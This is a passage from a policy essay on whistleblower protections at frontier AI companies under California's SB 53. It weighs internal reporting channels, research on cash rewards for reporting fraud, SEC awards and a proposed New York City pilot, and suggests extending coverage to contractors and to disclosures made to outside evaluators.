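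SB 53's internal channel has two useful features that most hotlines lack: monthly updates for the employee who raised the warning, and quarterly reports of it to directors. Arturo Béjar got neither when he emailed Zuckerberg in 2021. A company can still send updates for a year and change nothing, but its directors would then find it hard to tell a court that they hadn't known about the warning.

The evidence for rewards is stronger. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. In health care, people who report fraud against government programs can often collect a share of the money recovered. Of the employees named in the public record, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure, or had their duties changed significantly, which helps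 explain why a promise of legal protection may not be enough.

Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) later made a cleaner comparison between parts of the United States where court rulings had made rewards more or less attractive. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them. This suggests the extra cases weren't mostly frivolous.

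The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion in total. New York City's council has considered a similar pilot for AI whistleblowers, who would receive part of any fine on a company that broke the law. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the pilot as the first in the nation.

Offering a share of the fine would do little for an employee whose warning concerns something legal, because there would be no fine. The awards could also be too small. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. A fixed payment for information that leads to a confirmed safety problem would fit AI better, though an agency would need technical staff to decide which warnings qualified.

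Employees in California can take warnings to the attorney general, who has more power to respond than the agency that receives companies' incident reports, so an employee's warning could lead to action when the company's own report doesn't. California could strengthen this channel by covering everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, and by protecting disclosures to approved outside evaluators. The evaluators could be required to keep trade secrets confidential. A researcher in Korbak's position would then know in advance which conversations the law protected.
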